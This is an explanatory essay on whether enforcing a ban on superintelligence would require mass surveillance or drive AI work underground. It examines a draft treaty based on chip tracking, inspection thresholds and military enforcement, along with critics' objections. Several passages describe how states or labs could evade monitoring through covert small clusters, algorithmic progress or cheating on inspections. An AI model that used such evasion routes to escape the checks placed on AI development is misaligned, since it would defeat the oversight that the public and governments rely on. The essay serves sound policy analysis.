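# Would a ban on superintelligence require global surveillance or drive development underground?

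## The proposed ban and the objections to enforcing it

Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and many leading AI companies say they aim to build it within the coming decade. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the 30-word Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) reported the launch for the Associated Press. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman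 of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures.

In March 2023, the same organisation had asked for a milder measure, a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No major company complied. A pause is a temporary halt to frontier development, the work of making the most capable general AI systems more capable. A ban is a legal prohibition that lasts until stated conditions are met. Most arguments about enforcing a pause also apply to a ban, but a ban has no end date, so its enforcers must be able to keep enforcing it until the conditions are met.

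Some signatories object to the word "ban". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. This distinction matters less for enforcement than it seems to, because a regulator who lets developers proceed once they have shown that their system is safe still has to find those who never applied. The scope of the prohibition is also slightly unclear. The preamble to the Statement uses the definition given above, but the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, requiring only that the AI outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks.

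The Statement does not include an enforcement method, an enforcing body or a list of countries. Officers of the institute have since made more specific proposals. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to license AI companies, impose liability (criminal liability for executives), halt recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Four days later Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, urged governments to invest in hardware verification technology that could support a future deal between China and the United States. Verification gives one party to an agreement good reason to believe that another is complying. Neither Aguirre nor Brakel says who would inspect whom.

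Critics addressed that gap almost at once, and the blogger thezvi recorded the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that coordination strong enough to prevent this would itself be frightening. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander similarly defended stating the goal before the method, and asked why Ball's imagined enforcement regime would be worse than doing nothing.

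Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement, which seems right on this narrow point. A country that ends child labour within its borders has achieved its aim there whatever its neighbours do, but on the advocates' own view of the danger, banning superintelligence achieves little if a neighbour builds it. Tegmark's analogy does show that it is reasonable to state a goal before working out how to achieve it, but not that this particular goal can be achieved by acceptable means.

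### Compute, and why chips are the easiest input to count

Inspectors cannot wait until they can measure superintelligence, because by then somebody will have built it. Nobody knows what scale of training would reach dangerous capabilities either, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Advocates therefore propose limiting the inputs needed to build superintelligence.

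AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and for the most advanced systems it comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Training builds a model from data by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

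Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training, so a single H100 would need more than a century. Developers therefore run thousands of chips at once. They own many kinds of chips, so analysts measure their total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

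*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case for regulating AI through chips. Thousands of chips in one place draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Because a chip is a physical object, its owner can keep other people from using it, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset, a training program or a finished model can copy it again. Officials can count chips and work out how much computing they do. A few firms also dominate key steps in production, including designing chips, fabricating them and making the lithography machines that print the circuits, so a government knows where to start looking.

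Counting chips does not reveal how they are used, though. The same data centre can train a new model one month and run an old one the next, and nearly everyone who proposes a ban wants people to keep the AI they already have. Inspectors would therefore have to learn what the chips are doing. Even then, they would not be checking directly whether a system is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an ideal agreement might approve each project based on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, but that the science of AI safety is too immature for this, so a limit on training compute serves as a proxy.

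Compute also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a FLOP limit that blocks dangerous models today may permit them some years later. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) concludes that limits on chips would not be sufficient alone, since progress would continue through algorithms and data. A durable ban would then also have to cover restricted research, meaning AI research that an agreement forbids because it advances capabilities or undermines verification. Such research cannot be counted the way chips can, because, as Scher notes, chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint.

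### Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has drawn up a convenient catalogue of the objections. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. The answer mostly leans against long delays: move quickly to the capability, then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment. Late in the paper Bostrom puts the models aside and lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. Several are political or economic, such as a recession, or warnings that lose their credibility when no catastrophe follows. Five bear directly on enforcement:

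- Governments build a strong control apparatus to enforce the halt, and the future shifts in a more totalitarian direction. Behind this lies the fear of power concentration, in which one government, company or small group gains control that others can no longer check.
- Development carries on elsewhere. It goes underground, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states.
- The rules exempt national security, so AI work moves from civilian companies to the military. Bostrom mentions a greater emphasis on destructive uses, weaker democratic oversight, a higher risk of AI-assisted coups and perhaps less competent efforts to keep the systems under control.
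- States sign a treaty and some of them cheat. Each signatory does best if the others stop while it continues in a covert project, meaning prohibited development that it carries out in secret. Accusations of cheating may themselves set off a conflict.
- Hardware and algorithms keep improving during the halt. Lifting it then releases a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that nobody was using for training and that developers can suddenly turn to that purpose.

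Bostrom offers all of these as possibilities. He calls the ways of backfiring "many and quite plausible", but does not rank them or estimate their likelihood. He also allows that the effort could have benefits, such as more money for safety research as a softer alternative to a pause. His list is a good guide to the objections a critic can raise, but judging whether a ban would on balance make things worse requires comparing it with a world without one, where the same dangers exist in some form. Scher and colleagues make this comparison and admit that their treaty creates some pathways for "authoritarian risk", but judge that the present course carries more.

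### The tension between secrecy and surveillance

The objections cannot simply be added together, because those about underground work and cheating assume that the monitors see too little, while the one about a control apparatus assumes that they see a great deal. Tighter monitoring eases the fear of secret work but increases the fear of surveillance.

Bostrom describes the dilemma for an international prohibition. If enforcement is tight everywhere, AI development cannot continue anywhere, which raises the risk that the prohibition becomes permanent and that the enforcement regime eventually leads to some sort of global totalitarian system. If enforcement is loose, development continues only in states that refuse to join and in the covert programmes of signatories that cheat, so the remaining developers are those least inclined to be careful.

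If inspectors visited only the largest data centres, ordinary people would hardly notice. Sastry and colleagues recommend a similar approach, leaving small-scale computing out of any controls, partly to protect privacy. But a developer who can make progress with a modest cluster of chips would escape inspection. Lowering the size limit would require inspectors to enter more buildings. If the rules also covered algorithms, inspectors would need to know what researchers are working on. Scher lists tools for this that range from mild ones, such as protected channels for whistleblowers, to intrusive ones, such as sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' devices.

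Answering the other two objections would also require more oversight. A military exemption would spare governments from admitting foreign inspectors to secret sites, but it would also be the largest gap in the ban. To close it, states would have to accept inspections where they resist them most. Capping chip production and algorithm research as well would reduce the overhang, leaving less to release later, but someone would have to police both.

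A critic who presses all five objections at full strength against one design is therefore probably double-counting, though perhaps not entirely, because a badly built regime could be both intrusive and easy to evade. Its inspectors might read the files of law-abiding academics but miss a project run by the state that operates the monitoring. An advocate also cannot answer the objections separately, by promising close inspection to people worried about cheating and light inspection to people worried about privacy.

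Whether any level of monitoring can keep the dangers of both surveillance and underground development tolerable depends largely on how small a covert project can be and still matter. Governments can monitor buildings if such a project needs tens of thousands of chips, but they have to monitor people if a few dozen chips and a good idea are enough. Algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips needed over time, so a ban that starts with modest monitoring may later require more intrusive monitoring.

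### Three scopes of a ban

The strength of each objection also depends on who the ban would cover, and its advocates have not settled on this. In 2025 Tegmark told O'Brien that the aim was to stigmatise the race until "the U.S. government just steps in". By September 2026 Brakel was writing about an international deal that included both China and the United States.

A unilateral national ban needs the least surveillance. The government already has jurisdiction over its own companies, and one state could do everything on Aguirre's list through licences, courts and control of its market. The weakness of such a ban is that development can shift to other countries, where it remains lawful. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up if American companies paused. (This estimate dates from late 2025 and concerns catching up with the frontier,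 since nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence.) A country with a large market can put some pressure on foreign companies by excluding them from it, but this won't affect a military laboratory with nothing to sell. The national-security exemption is also most tempting under a unilateral ban. A government that stops its companies while rivals continue has an obvious reason to carry on in secret itself, and Bostrom therefore sees raised risks of militarisation and of coups from within. The overhang is a much weaker objection here, because the frontier keeps moving in other countries and unused computing power doesn't build up worldwide as it would during a long global halt.

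An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development, leaving cheating as the central worry. The strength of the objections depends largely on how long the agreement is meant to last. Bostrom describes a limited version in which both governments suspend large training runs for a finite period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. Surveillance is a weak objection to that version because the inspectors would be looking at idle machines, and a short suspension would give a covert project or an overhang less time to grow. Scher and colleagues think that an agreement meant to last would, without global enforcement, hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest country or company caught up. To extend it, the two powers would have to bring in or hold back everyone else, which they could attempt through sanctions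 and control of the chip supply. That would revive the fear of power concentration, since two governments would be deciding what the rest may build.

Under a global ban, developers could move only to states that stayed outside it or into covert projects. Bostrom grants that a prohibition on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid some of the militarisation and coup risk that a national ban with exemptions invites. The objection about a control apparatus is strongest against a global ban, because no outside power would be left to check the enforcers, and no country would be left to pull ahead and show that the ban was unjustified. The compute overhang would also be largest under a global ban that stopped training but let chip production continue. A global ban is also the furthest from being politically achievable. Aguirre recounts that when the UN General Assembly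 opened in September 2026, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared that humans must keep control of AI, and the next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

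## How advocates would enforce a ban through computer chips

The most detailed plan for a global ban is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to anyone outside it, which would give other countries a strong reason to join. The draft also restricts research, but it relies mainly on the assumption that governments can prevent large-scale training if they know where the chips are and what they are running.

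### Why the plan starts with chips

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has around 90% of the market for the advanced processors inside them. Most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three factories support. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, another essential part.

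There are so few producers because each stage is very complex and relies on equipment or parts that almost nobody else can supply. Anyone making AI chips in secret would have to reproduce several stages at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments scrapped all existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. China is a partial exception because it has an emerging supply chain of its own that already makes some notable AI chips. This complicates the plan, since China is also the country whose production the United States would most want to verify, and export controls give outsiders little control over chips made domestically.

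Governments could instead search for data centres, and the draft uses satellites for this. A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has a large footprint, its own electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature. But Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as only somewhat useful for finding a cluster of 1,000 chips, and of no use for finding one of 100. They rate sales records as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of every size down to 16 chips, because even a classified government project probably bought its hardware through traceable channels. They also argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which governments could not learn by watching every known data centre.

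### What the draft forbids

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a low limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation to train. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) own *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the frontier, partly to leave some room for better algorithms.

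Developers need permission for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. They must report the run in advance, submit all their code, give officials supervised access to their data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing before training starts, and officials can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities.

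A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit and released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot take those copies back, but they can forbid large modifications.

People could still run existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement began. Developers could build specialised systems for medicine, self-driving cars or industrial automation, and officials could allow some of these to exceed the main limit. The agreement would mainly prevent new, more capable general-purpose models.

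### Who would be inspected

Any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a household would need to connect 48 to 160 PCs to reach the limit. MIRI also describes 16 H100s as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. H100s often come in servers of eight, so the rule would apply once a building held three of these servers.

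The table shows how long each owner would need to reach the training thresholds, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips do low-precision arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP (permission needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (forbidden) | Inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household with one PC | about 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 to 3 years | roughly 100 to 300 years | No |
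| University laboratory with two eight-chip servers | 16 | 7 days | 2 years | No |
| University laboratory with three eight-chip servers | 24 | 5 days | 16 months | Yes |
| Large commercial data centre | 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | Yes, continuously |

Inspectors would never visit the household. The laboratory with three servers would have to register them, and might have to move them to a larger facility and use them remotely, much as customers of cloud computing companies already do. On a literal reading, two research groups with two servers each would also exceed the limit if they shared a building.

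The laboratory with two servers would escape inspection but still be bound by the law. It would need permission to train a model on all its chips for more than about a week, but the authorities would largely have to trust it to ask. It could also break the 10²³ limit on modifying older models in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues call the 16-chip limit only "plausibly sufficient" and would let officials lower it, perhaps to eight. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same limit and notes that it is twice what the book describes as clearly safe.

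### Finding the chips that already exist

Some plans would monitor only new chips, since these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reject this because the existing stock would remain large enough to be dangerous. They also reject a purely voluntary register because some owners would refuse to take part, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding something.

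Their draft therefore requires every owner above the limit to report. Officials would check the reports against other evidence, starting with the sales records of chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and of the companies that build servers. They would also interview construction workers and cooling engineers, and inspect any site with unusually high power use. One H100 draws about 700 watts, similar to an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. A few other industries need comparable amounts, and Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

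The search would begin with the largest sites:

- On the first day, inspectors start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents.
- By day 10 they have reached those above 1,000.
- By day 100 they have reached those above 100.
- Clusters between 16 and 100 take up to two years.

Most chips sit in a small number of large facilities, so officials would quickly bring most chips under monitoring but would take much longer to find most of the clusters.

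This schedule does not fit the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to locate and declare every covered cluster. The two-year estimate is probably more realistic. Scher and colleagues themselves expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are once officials had added cameras and other security. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move them into shared facilities, and governments might offer compensation or cheap electricity to encourage them. Collecting chips in fewer places makes them easier to inspect. It also makes them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, which is one of the policy's purposes, but governments may be less willing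 to accept this for their own chips.

### Tracking new chips and checking what they do

Officials would monitor new chips from the factory through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction.

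Members could usually buy chips from one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would require the agreement of both the United States and China. The stricter rule makes sense because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for much longer. Without it, a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as an ordinary treaty member. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

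Inspectors at a declared data centre would have to confirm that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones, a task known as chip-use verification. One method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so slow connections would allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips had been doing, and officials could rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched.

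Mechanisms built into the chips might eventually do part of this job by reporting how the chips are used or letting officials switch them off remotely. Scher and colleagues expect versions that are secure against a capable government to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the site, and owners would have to turn off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Such access has a precedent in the civilian nuclear industry, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant.

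Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty proposal, acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Inspectors can look for a few physical signs of new training, but checking that an existing model is not helping to design its successor is much harder. The draft treaty permits more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at facilities that matter for national security. This would make the treaty easier for armed forces and intelligence agencies to accept, but it would weaken inspection in the places where a rival would most suspect cheating.

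### Who decides, and what happens to violators

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus, at first with only the United States and China as members. A Coalition Technical Body would maintain the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its head could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

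A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the accused would have to give within five days. The next step would be a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

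The two-member Council's obvious weakness is that a challenge inspection requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own soil. Under the draft, each could apparently also block a finding of guilt against itself. As a remedy, Scher and colleagues propose independent verification, in which each power would keep using its own intelligence agencies and would receive everything the Technical Body knew. Refusing an inspection would presumably also raise suspicion. Still, between the two countries that matter most, this arrangement is closer to mutual spying with some agreed inspections than to enforcement by an international authority.

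The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty has nearly the same technical rules but different institutions. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, overseen by a council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A simple majority could order a challenge inspection, so no country could veto one. The agency would keep the details of lawful training runs from other governments, whereas the Technical Body would share them with the US and Chinese governments. The 15-member design protects better against cheating by a great power, but great powers would probably be less willing to sign it.

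If diplomacy failed, both drafts would permit force. Members should normally try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. After that, a member could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware in a military strike. The member would need credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, and would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It would not need prior approval, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Countries outside the agreement could be attacked too. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

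Scher and colleagues mention Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These examples make the threat believable against a weaker country, but they are much less informative about the United States and China, since Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but it is hard to imagine either power trusting that promise enough to bomb the other's data centres.

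No government is close to adopting any of this. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route in which the United States and China would begin by tracking their own chips and issuing a joint declaration on prohibited uses of AI. The two countries would then exchange confidential information each year, warn each other of major training runs, and jointly test inspection methods before accepting binding limits.

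### What other campaigners would monitor

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, also relies on the narrow supply chain, but its public proposals are far less specific. Its chief executive, Miotti (2026), emphasises in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that data centres are large and easy to see from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. In Miotti's plan, the United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement, which members would enforce with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. The plan sets no cluster limit and does not mention military strikes. A system that relied on satellites would miss most of the smaller clusters that the Scher draft tries to register, so it would be less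 intrusive and easier to evade.

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, also written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on building new data centres in the United States. They argue that it would not address the risk directly and would still leave room to develop dangerous AI. They want to prohibit superintelligence itself instead. The Scher draft would similarly allow data centres, and even chip production, to continue under supervision.

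The Future of Life Institute's proposals focus more on companies than on chips. The licences and executive liability that Aguirre called for in September 2026 would give regulators power over known developers without requiring universities to register their servers. Judging by Brakel's proposal, the institute would leave chip monitoring to a later deal with China. The institute's proposals also differ from Scher and colleagues' in how early they would intervene. In *Chapter 8* of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposed preventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks. The difference may be small in practice, because Scher and colleagues also want to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

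### Whether the design would have worked in November 2025

Scher and colleagues believed that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today", and the version published in July 2026 kept those words. They added that advances in AI could weaken the agreement. Nobody has tried it, so the best way to judge it for now is to examine whether its assumptions are reasonable.

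The training limit looks sound for 2025, since dozens of models had already exceeded it and none was a superintelligence. The draft also assumed that people could safely keep running those models. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If these systems could, inspectors would have to monitor what people used them for, and it was unclear how difficult that would be.

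This second assumption has become harder to defend. Miotti reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and that leading companies were cutting humans out of AI development. A government adopting the same text in late 2026 would have to decide which existing models people could still run, which the original design was meant to avoid. The claim that the design was sufficient was therefore more plausible in November 2025 than when it reappeared in July 2026. In September 2026, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act at once instead of waiting for another warning shot.

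A country might also abandon the agreement openly. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run a hundred times larger than the limit in about 12 days, so other countries would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and are optimistic that good monitoring and a real willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. For governments that want more protection, they suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side permanently shut down the other's chips.

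Better algorithms are the most serious threat to a system built on counting chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 H100s today would take about five after one year and about a fifth of one after four years, which is within the range of a home PC. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, produced about two years' worth of improvement by itself. The draft's limits include some margin for this, but nobody knows how much is needed.

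Chip controls alone would therefore probably have delayed development by a few years, not the decades that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary. Their claim that the controls would be enough depends on research restrictions also slowing algorithmic progress. If those restrictions failed, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers to keep the same level of control. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable anyway.

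## The argument that enforcement would bring mass surveillance and concentrate power

Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor ordinary computers, even if better algorithms made the chip limits they propose useless. Critics of a ban doubt that governments committed to one would show the same restraint. Their political objection combines three claims, about how far enforcement would have to reach, who could still build advanced AI once the law had stopped everyone else, and what governments would do with their new powers. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

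### Whether a lasting ban would need a world government

Bostrom made the claim about reach in general form in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises the paper, summarises its reasoning. Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly increases human welfare, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present situation, in which no authority can reliably stop every state and individual from doing something terrible. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output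 of more than half that lasts over a decade.

One of Bostrom's examples is a world of "easy nukes", where a few people can set off a nuclear explosion without help from a state. Policing 99% of the population would not be enough in that world, because the other 1% could still destroy cities. Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag that constantly records sound and video, an AI scans the recordings for suspicious activity, and armed officers respond when it finds some. Every state has to take part, since a single lax one would leave all the others exposed. Bostrom says the possibility of a black ball gives us some reason to favour stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, but he does not say that these would be desirable on balance.

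*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. It could protect people only by staying in power, so it would have to hunt down dissenters. At least 15% of humanity would probably resent it strongly, so a government that killed its opponents could cause what Bostrom defines as devastation. The essay notes that the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's population. These are good reasons to fear global surveillance, but they are much weaker reasons to oppose inspections of data centres, and superintelligence cannot yet be built as easily as the "easy nuke" in Bostrom's thought experiment. Whether the objection applies to an AI ban depends on whether enforcement would expand from monitoring data centres to monitoring people.

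Critics of an indefinite AI pause have argued since 2023 that enforcing one would bring mass surveillance and concentrate power. They argue that a country that broke the ban could replace human labour with AI, and within a decade it might be richer than the rest of the world combined. Most governments lose revenue to tax havens, but they have never managed to get rid of them, because a country can attract capital by setting a low tax rate. A country would gain far more by breaking an AI ban. To prevent that for long, the enforcers would need authority over every country, and they might have to fight the ones that refused to join.

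Falling costs would then make individuals a threat as well as states. If the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate, thirty years of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so if governments made it ten times as expensive by restricting chips, ordinary progress would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, that improvement alone would cancel it in about two years. Small groups and individual researchers can find better algorithms, so stopping this progress would mean policing what most people regard as free speech. The critics conclude that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, though they say they are uncertain.

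This argument is much stronger for a ban of fifty years than for one of ten. A country can become a tax haven by passing a law, but an AI haven needs chips, which for now come from a supply chain that a few governments could control. The historical fall in prices also came from a competitive industry selling to anyone, and smugglers would not get the same prices from supervised factories. The comparison with the brain shows what may eventually be possible. Current methods must be far less efficient than the brain, since dozens of models have passed 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming superintelligent. But a ban with no end date also has to work in the long run, and there the critics seem to me to be right about the direction of change, if not its speed.

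The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies more bluntly in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, his review of a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to treat AI chips somewhat like ingredients for weapons of mass destruction. He wrote that a small minority attack such proposals as a call for "a global totalitarian surveillance state", when the proposals describe ordinary policy in many sectors. He was defending export controls on chips, not a ban. His reply seems right for those controls, since governments already license sales of dangerous materials without watching the whole population. It extends fairly naturally to registering large data centres, but not to limits on what researchers may study, which have no ordinary counterpart in most of computer science.

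Ordinary arms controls also sometimes fail. In the same review, Mowshowitz points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it. The world has lived with that failure, and a few more like it, without creating a world government. This is little comfort to advocates of a ban, who believe that a single successful violation could be fatal. The more dangerous someone thinks superintelligence is, the harder it is for them to accept the imperfect enforcement that is tolerable in other arms control.

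### Ball's argument that a ban would create a monopoly

Ball's objection applies whether or not computing is cheap. He debated Tegmark on the podcast *Doom Debates* in November 2025, and Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has the transcript. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, began with the difficulty of defining superintelligence in a statute. He imagined a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up many sciences including AI research, and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it would not necessarily be dangerous, but that a legal definition would probably cover it anyway. He thought that in practice governments would allow the next generation of models and forbid the one after that because it sounded too frightening.

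Governments would then need to find out whether the forbidden system was safe. Ball argued that researchers would have to build the system, or at least large parts of it, and test it in a confined setting, because they could not settle the question by speculation. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do this. That group would have a monopoly and might be "a global governmental cartel of some kind", which Ball thought could also be dangerous.

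The objection about concentrated power matters most at the end of a ban. A ban with no research exception creates no monopoly, because nobody builds superintelligence, but researchers may then never produce the evidence that would justify lifting it. Once governments allow an exception, they have to choose who gets it, and whoever they choose will have the most capable AI in the world while the ban still applies to everyone else. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a broad scientific consensus on safety but doesn't specify who would do the experiments.

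Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. He proposed something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Society would list the harms it will not accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Companies would have to show independent experts, with no money at stake, that the risks of their system were acceptably small. The rules would be light for a translation program and strict for a very powerful general system. Tegmark cited nuclear power as a model, because a company must show by calculation that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before it may start building. He expected AI tools for medicine and driving to flourish under these rules. Superintelligence would have to wait, perhaps for 20 years, because nobody could yet show that it was safe enough.

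Requiring a company to prove that its product is safe largely addresses the problem of definition, because the requirement applies whatever the product is called. It only partly addresses the problem of monopoly. Any company could apply, so the law would not choose a single one. But a drug company can make a new pill and test it on a few volunteers before seeking permission to sell it, whereas advocates of a ban think the danger from superintelligence begins when somebody builds it. A company would therefore need permission before building, as it does for a reactor, but engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown only because they understand reactors well.

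The disagreement therefore depends on whether experiments with weaker AI can show that a stronger system would be safe. If they can, hundreds of laboratories could run them on models that a ban leaves legal, and the cartel Ball describes would be unnecessary. If they can't, someone would eventually need special permission to build the stronger system. Nobody knows which is true, and neither Tegmark's analogy with medicine nor Ball's remark about speculation shows which.

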